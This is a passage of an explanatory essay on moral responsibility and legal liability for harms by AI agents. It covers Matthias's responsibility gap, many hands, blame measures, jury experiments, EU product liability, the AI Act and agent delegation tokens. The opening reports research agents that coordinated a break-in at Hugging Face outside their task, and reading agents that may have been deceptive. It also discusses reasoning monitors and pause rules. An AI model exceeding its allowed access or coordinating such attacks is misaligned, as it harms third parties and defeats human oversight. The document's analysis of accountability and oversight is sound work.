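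The agents failed the tracking test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, which was a decisive reason to leave it alone. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join for that reason. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. The setting seems to have mattered as well as the model. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which the July tests had left out.

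Tracing is harder to judge. The actions lead back to people at OpenAI, who trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, chose to run it with reduced safeguards and approved the restart on 7 July. But the condition also requires that at least one of them understood what the system could do, and OpenAI's accounts identify nobody who knew, before the attack, that its agents could organise themselves on this scale. Combining what the team in May, the responders in June and the leaders in July each knew would come closer to meeting the condition, but a single person must have that understanding.

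Control in the narrower sense, the ability to stop the system, was available for some of this time. On 27 June the on-call staff could have recommended ending the test, but they did not understand enough to have a good reason to do so.

The attack was hard to understand even afterwards. METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading for them. These agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and they made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR could not rule out that some of the reading agents had been deceptive. The totals for agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of who led whom and why.

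OpenAI now writes that companies must keep AI systems "under meaningful human control", but doesn't define the phrase. Some of its new measures fit the two conditions, tracking and tracing, fairly well. Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions should improve tracking, because a "GO" from another agent would no longer count as permission. Tracing should be easier with clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

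The most useful change may be a rule that staff pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. Under this rule, they could have paused it before anyone understood what was happening.

The rule depends on an alert reaching someone. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

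## Moral responsibility when action is shared

After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could fairly ask people at OpenAI what they had known and why they had restarted the tests. Some philosophers expect that machines that learn will also cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. In his account, a responsible person can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a fair target of feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Either way, she must have had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

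For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and by using the machine as directed, the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns her house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

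A machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no such manual. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. They might leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since it was installed. Nobody in the building told it to ignore her, either. Since trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable, this one doesn't show that the programmers did their work badly.

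The general argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers of a machine that learns in use cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, because that depends on what it has met since.
3. Its operators often cannot predict or correct it either, because it is faster than they are, has information they lack, or works where supervision would cost too much.
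4. So for some harms, no person had enough control to be responsible.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Matthias says little in defence of step 5. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, defends it by arguing that a robot cannot suffer from punishment. Matthias thinks we cannot simply give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for programs that people can fully check.

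Harms for which no one is responsible are not new. Radio signals from a technician steering a vehicle on Mars can take 20 minutes to arrive. If she loses the vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, we do not blame her, and society bears the cost. The lack of a responsible person matters more when a machine injures someone, because the victim can reasonably demand an explanation.

### Who might still be answerable

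The weakest step is the claim that responsibility requires prediction. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that if you choose to run a device you know to be dangerous and random, you can be responsible for the harm it does because you took the risk, even if you could not foresee the outcome. Matthias rejects statistical prediction of a machine's behaviour because it does not rule out errors, but people often make responsible decisions without guarantees. A manufacturer that knows how often its lifts strand someone can decide whether that is acceptable, warn its customers and provide a way to call for help. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts with undisclosed dangers, but treats this as a separate point. It is a different fault, but the executive could still hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

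This reply is less convincing when nobody had reason to imagine that kind of harm. A company that knows its system sometimes behaves in unforeseen ways takes a risk by releasing it, but it is hard to say how much precaution would have been enough.

Nyholm replies that most automated systems do not act independently. He distinguishes an agent that follows rules while supervised by someone who can stop it from an agent that can understand criticism and then defend or change what it does. He treats automated driving as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does, and he looks among those people for who is responsible, as we would in a team with a leader.

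He begins with two crashes from 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus, and the company admitted "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars. Those promises are evidence of the companies' control, because a company that can change how all its cars detect trucks can prevent crashes in a way that no driver can, even if it could not predict the one in May.

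"Collaboration" may be the wrong word. Collaborators normally share an aim and know that they do, and a car may do neither. If the car is an instrument, much the same conclusion follows more simply, because people are responsible for the instruments they use. The people involved may not be collaborating with one another either. The engineers who trained a model, the firm that built a product on it and the customer who bought the product may never have agreed on anything. A supervisor with fifty agents may have only nominal control over most of them.

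These replies make the gap much smaller, but some harms will still occur even when everyone takes reasonable care. Nyholm discusses a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that all users of automated cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would compensate victims, but many people would still want somebody to be punished, and John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap". The wish to punish is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment, so if everyone was careful, the right response may be to pay the victim and explain what happened.

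### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. Each may have known and controlled a good deal, so there are many candidates for responsibility, unlike in Matthias's gap.

We can tell the two apart by asking whether each person could reasonably have done something to prevent the harm, given what she knew or should have found out. There is a responsibility gap if nobody could have, and a problem of many hands if several people could. The Hugging Face incident looks more like a problem of many hands, because several teams at OpenAI each had some of the information and some power to act.

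Outsiders can easily confuse cases where nobody is responsible with cases where the responsible people can't be found. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and that this is harder to give for a complex system. But failing to find the responsible people does not show that there are none. An organisation also has a motive to confuse the two, because it looks better if nobody could have known about the problem than if several people each knew part of it.

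The two problems also need different remedies. An organisation can address the problem of many hands by deciding beforehand who will answer for each part of the work. Naming someone does little about a responsibility gap, because that person would have no more control than before. The useful decisions in that case are whether to run the system at all and who will pay if it does harm.

### How decisive was each act?

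Many hands raise the question of how much each contribution mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on how close an act came to being decisive. If an act was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters scores 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

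Suppose a burglar poses as a roofer and asks the siblings Maria, Jonas and Elif for the door code to their late mother's house. All three tell him what they know, and he empties the house. If each knows the whole code, any one answer would have been enough. Maria's answer would have been decisive only if both Jonas and Elif had kept quiet, so k = 2 and she scores 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Jonas and Elif score the same. But if each knows only two of the six digits, the burglar needed all three answers. Maria could have stopped him by herself, so k = 0 and she scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1, as do Jonas and Elif.

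The scores add up to 1 in one version and to 3 in the other, so they are not shares. For shares we can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. To calculate it, we list every order in which the three siblings could answer, and in each order we assign the whole burglary to the sibling whose answer first makes it possible. A sibling's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which the burglary is assigned to them. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The burglary is assigned to whoever answers first if any one answer is enough, and to whoever answers last if all three are needed. Each sibling is first in two of the six orders and last in two, so everyone's Shapley value is 2/6 = 1/3 in both versions.

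| Answers the burglar needed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Any two of the three | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Maria's and one of the other two | Maria 1, the others 1/2 each | Maria 2/3, the others 1/6 each |

Shapley values add up to the whole, so they can be used to divide a repair bill. The degree of responsibility is more informative for preventing the next burglary, because it shows whether one careful person would have been enough to stop the last one. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering. If each component scores 1/3 for keeping a system working, the system can survive the failure of any two.

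The score also depends on how we describe the event, so two people who agree on every fact can calculate different scores. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy, who never miss, both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only her throw is a cause. If we insist that Billy's rock would otherwise have hit, she scores 1/2, because her throw would have been decisive only if he had held back. If we allow for the possibility of his rock missing, she scores 1.

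We can't tell whom to blame from either measure. Suppose Elif recognised the burglar and wanted him to succeed, while he fooled Maria and threatened Jonas with a knife. None of the numbers in the table would change. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives. President Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

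They do define a "degree of blame" that takes account of what a person knows. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each was. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

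The result depends on whose knowledge we put into the calculation. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 when the drug kills a patient. If she should have read about them and checked the patient's blood pressure, we can use what she would then have known, and her blame is high. The calculation does not determine what she should have read. It also still leaves out intentions, so a marksman who volunteered and one who shot under threat get the same 1/10.

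### The moral crumple zone

People rarely calculate anything when they assign blame after an accident, and they may blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology and its designers and managers.

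One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, so cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were no use because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

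Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But engineers had designed a control room that misled the operators, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe and cut corners on testing valves. "Human error" could have covered the engineers and managers too, but the coverage focused on the operators.

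A moral crumple zone is nearly the reverse of a responsibility gap. Matthias would excuse the operator because she lacked control, and would then find nobody else to hold responsible. Elish thinks that the public often blames the operator anyway, and so overlooks the people who had more control. Both can be right about the same accident, because the public can blame an operator who doesn't deserve it. Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which show that this can happen but not how often.

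### How people divide blame

Experiments can measure part of this, but their results differ on whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, review three studies from 2025. Mei and colleagues found that people blamed humans less than automated systems for what self-driving cars did, and Brailsford and colleagues found that people tended to give AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. Qiao and colleagues found little difference in healthcare.

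In their own experiments, Carro and Lagnado varied who did what. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story in which someone hacks into bank accounts, then rated how much each party was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. The stories closely fit the scheme of goal, choice and execution.

| What happens in the story | Configuration | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
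|---|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking banks | Person–person–AI | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks an AI to make money, and it decides to hack banks | Person–AI–AI | 50 | 74 |
| An AI decides to seek power, and hacks banks for money | AI–AI–AI | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking banks, and he does | AI–AI–person | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and he decides to hack banks | AI–person–person | 94 | 26 |

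Blame depended heavily on who chose to hack. When the AI made that choice instead of the person, the AI's blame rating rose from 47 to 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also set the goal. In that story, the person had used the AI but had asked for neither the goal nor the hacking, and participants still gave him a blame rating of 49.

People also got more blame than AI systems for playing the same part. A person who only carried out the hacking got a blame rating of 87, while an AI that did so got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to deviate from its instructions, so the difference need not be prejudice. A man who robs banks because a program told him to could have refused. The ratings suggest that people who do wrong on an AI's instructions should not expect the instructions to excuse them.

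The other two experiments show how easily blame moves between people. In one, the researchers added a developer who had either ignored a safety test or never run it. Participants treated the developer as an important cause, and their ratings of the user fell, but the AI's hardly changed. In the other, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame dropped from 50 to 28, even though he had done exactly the same thing and participants could blame others without lowering his rating. So a company could make its customers or itself look less guilty just by describing its product in more detail.

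All of these stories involve the same crime, and most participants had probably never experienced anything like it. The direction in which the ratings moved matters more than their exact values.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot be held at fault. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each judged two accidents from a set of four that included a faked kidnapping call and the loss of a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, its user and the AI. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided the 100% again among the other three.

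Of the 190 jurors in this part of the analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One juror gave 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted important data and none to the company, which the juror thought had not been directly involved. Jurors who thought of AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame them. Three jurors gave identical answers to one case at first, but their answers later differed.

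| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's entire share of the blame to the company. Juror B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Juror C cut the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user. If we think the company should absorb the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). If we count only shifts beyond proportional scaling, as with juror C, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%).

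The higher figure therefore depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not fully endorse. The lower figure is more worrying, because those jurors increased the victim's or the user's relative share although they had learned nothing new about either. Some may have changed their minds anyway, but we cannot tell how many, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

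The jurors also answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of these duties and abilities received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Ordinary judgements seem to roughly follow the considerations that philosophers recommend, and to become less reliable when one of the parties drops out.

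### Whether the combination can be responsible

If responsibility is so hard to divide, we could hold the whole combination responsible. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of combination. In one, a person uses a device that has no independence, and the result is still one agent with altered abilities. In the other, separate agents act together.

Their example of an extended person is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates during attacks of anxiety. He gets a smartwatch that warns him when an attack is coming and reminds him how to calm down, and his behaviour improves. It is unclear whether he deserves less credit because behaving well now takes less effort, or as much as before because he always meant well. Either way, the credit belongs to Ilari, not to him and the watch as a pair. Like Mari's shirt, the watch also changes what others may expect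 of him, so if he leaves it at home on purpose and then hits someone, his coach has a reason to be less forgiving.

Combinations of separate agents are more like committees and companies. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with views that differ from those of their members. The usual illustration is the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the reasons for a decision conflict with the majority vote on the decision.

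Suppose a hiring website settles pay disputes with a panel made up of the client, the client's AI assistant and an employee of the site. The rule is that a courier gets his fee if his photograph is genuine and he followed his instructions.

| Panel member | Is the photograph genuine? | Did he follow his instructions? | Should he be paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
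| Employee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on the fee, it refuses to pay the courier but cannot give him a reason, because a majority believes that his photograph is genuine and a majority believes that he followed his instructions. If it votes on the two conditions instead, it pays him and can explain why, although only the assistant thought he should be paid.

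A group that wants to be able to answer for its decisions must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit consider such a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge its options on the evidence, and can control which one it chooses. This responsibility is in addition to whatever its members bear individually. Holding the group responsible is useful when each member followed a reasonable procedure and the result was still unfair, because the courier can then complain to the website, which can change its rule.

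A group with an AI member can still meet these conditions if the group as a whole can understand a complaint and respond to it. A company that uses hundreds of AI agents can do this through its staff. The case is less clear for the agents on the message board in July. Their roles and vetoes gave them some of the structure of a group agent, but whether they could understand a complaint in more than a functional sense is as disputed for the group as for any single agent. Calling them responsible could also help the people who launched them avoid blame.

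### Ana, Ben and the assistant

Ana's errand is too loosely organised for any of this. She, Ben and the assistant have no procedure for making decisions together, and they stop working together once Ben is paid. If the neighbour whose parcel Ben took wants an explanation, the three of them cannot give one as a group.

The measures of causation do not help her much either. The parcel would have stayed where it was if any one of Ana's request, the assistant's instructions or Ben's mistake at the counter had been missing. Each of the three acts therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3, although Ana only asked for what was hers. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal or typical. That could explain why Ben's act stands out, since people ask for their parcels every day and seldom take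 someone else's.

Ben is the first person to consider, since he had the right tracking number and could have compared it with the label. If he thought there was a 2% chance that he had the wrong parcel, his degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If he should have read the label, his degree of blame rises to 1, because he would then have known the parcel was wrong. Reading the label is a small thing to expect of a courier.

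The assistant could have caught the mistake while Ben was still at the counter, but it approved his photograph. It followed rules under Ana's supervision, which in Nyholm's terms makes it a supervised agent and not one that can answer criticism. So the people behind it have to explain why it approved the photograph. The developer should answer for the approval if it sold the assistant as able to check errands and knew that the assistant approved almost any picture of a parcel. If Ana had noticed this on earlier errands and kept relying on the assistant, she shares the responsibility.

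If the assistant had copied the number from the wrong email and Ben had matched that number exactly, Ben would have done nothing wrong. If the developer had also tested the assistant carefully and Ana had had no reason for doubt, nobody would deserve blame, and there would be a small responsibility gap. Somebody would still have to return the parcel and explain what happened. Ana would be well placed to do this because the errand was hers, and she could do it without admitting fault.

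The neighbour, however, might blame Ben. The clerk remembers Ben's face, and nobody at the post office has heard of the assistant, so Ben is likely to become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a mistake in software he never saw. The bank-hacking experiments suggest the same, although the people in those stories knew they were committing a crime and Ben did not. If Ben can show the instructions he received, the neighbour has a reason to look beyond him. Someone could also blame the neighbour for not collecting his parcel sooner.

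When more people or assistants are involved, responsibility for the same mistake may fall differently. If a thousand assistants make it on one morning, the developer should be questioned first, since each user sees only one mix-up. If Ana makes it at work, where her employer has her approve forty errands an hour, whoever set that rate should be questioned first.

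## Legal liability and records of delegation

The neighbour whose parcel Ben took by mistake may care less about who deserves blame than about who has to pay. That usually depends on whether the person or company behind an act used a tool, an employee, a contractor or an agent. An AI system that gives a person instructions doesn't fit any of these categories well.

### Acting through tools and people

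Someone who causes damage with a tool is liable if she used it carelessly. A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). If the tool was defective, its manufacturer may also be liable.

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability and usually justify it by the employer's control over the work and profit from it. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, is generally not liable for the contractor's mistakes, but can be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly or ordering the act that did the damage. The details vary from country to country.

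An agent in the legal sense can also make contracts for a principal. If a hospital lets a buyer order supplies, it has to pay for what she orders, possibly even if she exceeds a spending limit the supplier couldn't have known about. An agent may be an employee or a contractor, so the power to make contracts for someone doesn't determine who pays for accidents.

### An AI in the middle

Nobody can sue Ana's assistant, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, still allows a program to form a contract, even if no person reviewed what it did. A court may then have to decide whose contract it is, and JURIST names the developer, the account holder and the platform as candidates. If Ben wants his fee, he usually has the best claim against the account holder, because she connected the assistant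 and supplied the money.

Liability for accidents is harder to settle. Suppose a firm's dispatcher carelessly copies the wrong tracking number and someone is harmed as a result. The firm is liable, however carefully it trained her. If the firm replaces her with an AI system that makes the same mistake, and a court treats the system as a tool, the person harmed has to show that the firm was careless or that the product was defective. The firm could therefore reduce its liability by automating the job, even though it still directs and profits from the work.

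One remedy would be to hold the firm liable for the system's mistakes as if the system were an employee. Critics can object that vicarious liability requires the employee to have done something wrong, and that carelessness has no clear meaning for software. But a court could ask whether a careful dispatcher would have made the same mistake, which is no harder to answer for a program than for a person.

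In the best-known decision in this area, a British Columbia tribunal ruled in February 2024 on Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. As a small-claims ruling, the decision binds only the parties. It also leaves open who is liable when an AI hires or directs people, because this chatbot only gave information.

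### Employee, contractor or neither

Ben's status also affects who pays for his mistakes. Hiring platforms usually try to settle that status by contract. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* classifies people who do small online tasks as independent contractors and bars them from presenting themselves as a client's employee or agent. RentAHuman invites customers to choose "who represents you on the ground", which sounds closer to agency, but a court would not decide a worker's status from a slogan.

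Courts often look beyond the contract to how much control one party had over the other. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled routes, fares and access to the app. In British law, "worker" is a category between employee and self-employed. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite result for similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's highest court changed its position in July 2025 after Uber altered its app.

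JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. This is persuasive for someone who takes instructions from the same system every day. Ben accepted one errand, could have declined it and chose his own route, so he was probably a contractor even though his instructions were exact. A court might use different tests to decide whether he is owed a minimum wage and whether someone else must pay for his mistakes.

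### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive still covers products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on the 9th. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. An assistant that came onto the market in summer 2026 remains under the old rules. The deadline for member states to write the new rules into their own law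 was 9 December.

The directive deals with part of the responsibility gap in Matthias's example of lifts that learned by trial and error and stranded an executive. A court deciding whether the lifts were defective must consider the effect of their ability to keep learning. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The executive would probably get nothing for her missed meeting, because the directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and professional data.

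A person who carries out an AI's instructions is not a product, so if Ben drops a vase, the neighbour has no product liability claim for his clumsiness. If the assistant had instead sent a delivery robot that dropped the vase because of a faulty gripper, the robot's manufacturer could be liable without having been careless. The directive also protects Ben. If a defective assistant sends him down an unsafe staircase and he falls, he can claim from the assistant's manufacturer, whether he is an employee or a contractor.

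Several other provisions help claimants who cannot inspect the software. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

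A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes terms in which a large AI provider makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms may determine which company ultimately pays, but they cannot stop a claim under the directive.

### The AI Act's division of duties

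The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies and allows authorities to fine them, but does not itself give victims compensation. It mainly distinguishes between providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users. "Deployer" is narrower than "user" as this reference uses the word, because it excludes personal, non-professional use. Ana is not a deployer when she uses the assistant to send for her own parcel, but her employer is if it has her use the assistant for work.

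Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which can include systems used in employment. An assistant designed to choose among couriers may qualify, but one that only finds a tracking number probably does not. A business that changes a general assistant's purpose so that the assistant becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, according to the Act's text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

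Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Requiring authority rules out a supervisor who can see a mistake but may not cancel the job. Neither requirement limits how many systems one person may oversee, so someone who approves forty errands an hour could satisfy the wording.

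These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and similar fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A hiring assistant sold in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from the oversight rules for years.

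Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) discusses transparency rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it probably covers the assistant's messages to Ben. He could know that an AI wrote them and still not know whom to sue if it wrongly rejected his photograph.

### Cases and statutes on AI agents

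Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that the system caused it. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something. It was still a bill when the law firm Dickinson Wright described it in November.

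The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reported in October 2026 that courts had mostly not yet dealt with such cases. A California nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to block the company from developing new models unless an outside group approved its safety measures. Criminal charges would be harder to prove, because most crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a developer may have had none of these when an agent broke the law on its own.

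### Who could be liable for the parcel

Applied to Ana's errand, these rules give the neighbour several people and companies to pursue.

| Party | Possible ground | Facts that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | He took someone else's property | Whether the label matched his instructions, and whether local law requires carelessness |
| Ana | She was careless, or Ben was her employee | What she knew about the assistant's mistakes, and how closely it controlled Ben |
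| Ana's employer, if the errand was for work | Ana was careless at work, or the employer set up the approvals badly | How many errands she had to approve, and whether she had time to check them |
| The hiring platform | It was careless, or Ben was its employee | What it promised to verify, and whether it set his pay or penalised refusals |
| The assistant's developer | The assistant was defective, or its design was careless | When it came onto the market, what kind of damage occurred, and what the developer had promised |

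The post office is a further possibility, since it handed over a parcel to someone with no right to it.

Ben may be liable even if the number he was given was wrong and he matched it perfectly. In common-law countries, taking someone else's goods can be a civil wrong called conversion, even if the taker honestly believed he was entitled to them. Ben might then be able to recover what he had to pay from Ana, because he was following instructions given on her behalf. In a legal system that requires carelessness for liability, he would have a good defence.

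If the neighbour gets his parcel back undamaged the next morning, he may have no loss worth claiming. If a vase in it breaks, he has to choose whom to claim against. To claim against the developer under the new directive, he would have to show that the assistant was unsafe, not just unhelpful, because it could not recognise a wrong label, and that a proper check would have stopped Ben at the counter. If he can show both, the developer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to Ben's mistake. A claim against Ben needs less proof, but Ben may be unable to pay.

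### Identifying an agent and its principal

All these claims depend on evidence of who told whom to do what. At present, agents often log in as their users. The post office's website would then record only Ana as the user, even if the assistant made every click. Engineers propose giving each agent an identifier that links it to an accountable party, together with a record of what that party allowed it to do.

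Many websites use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let one program act on another service for a person, such as a calendar app that reads a user's email. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is a single handover, from one program to one service. Agents, however, may work unattended for hours and pass tasks to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token, a digital credential, that names both the person who delegated the task and the agent that is acting.

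### One delegation record, step by step

The following record for Ana's errand is invented, but it combines existing proposals. The first three steps follow *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The check before payment follows *Provable Authority* (2026), which also describes payment systems from Google and Visa.

1. Ana logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is. It issues a signed ID token. The signature is a code that only the provider can produce and anyone can check.
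2. She registers the assistant as her delegate and issues a delegation token. This allows it to hire one person today to collect one parcel, for no more than $30.
3. The assistant puts both tokens into a signed file called a verifiable credential, which it shows to the hiring platform.
4. The platform checks the signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that Ana has not withdrawn her permission. It then gives the assistant an access token that names Ana and the assistant separately.
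5. The assistant offers Ben $25 to collect parcel 4471. The platform computes a hash of the offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the number or the fee. It reserves $25 of Ana's $30 and issues a payment permission that works only once and only for this offer.
6. Ben accepts. The platform stores his acceptance with the time and the exact instructions.
7. Ben uploads his photograph. The platform stores its hash, the assistant's approval and the receipt for the payment.

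Suppose the neighbour complains a week later. If Ana's parcel was number 4471 but the label in the photograph reads 4417, Ben made the mistake and the assistant missed it. If Ana's parcel was 4417 and the assistant wrote 4471, Ben followed the assistant's mistake. Either way, Ben can show that he did not invent the job, and the neighbour has a named person to contact.

Reserving money before each payment matters most when several agents share a budget. Suppose two siblings, Maria and Jonas, budget $500 for repairs to their mother's house. Their AI assistants check the balance at the same moment, see $500, and each spend $300, going $100 over budget. If the first request reserves its $300 before the second can proceed, the second fails because only $200 is left.

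### What the record cannot prove

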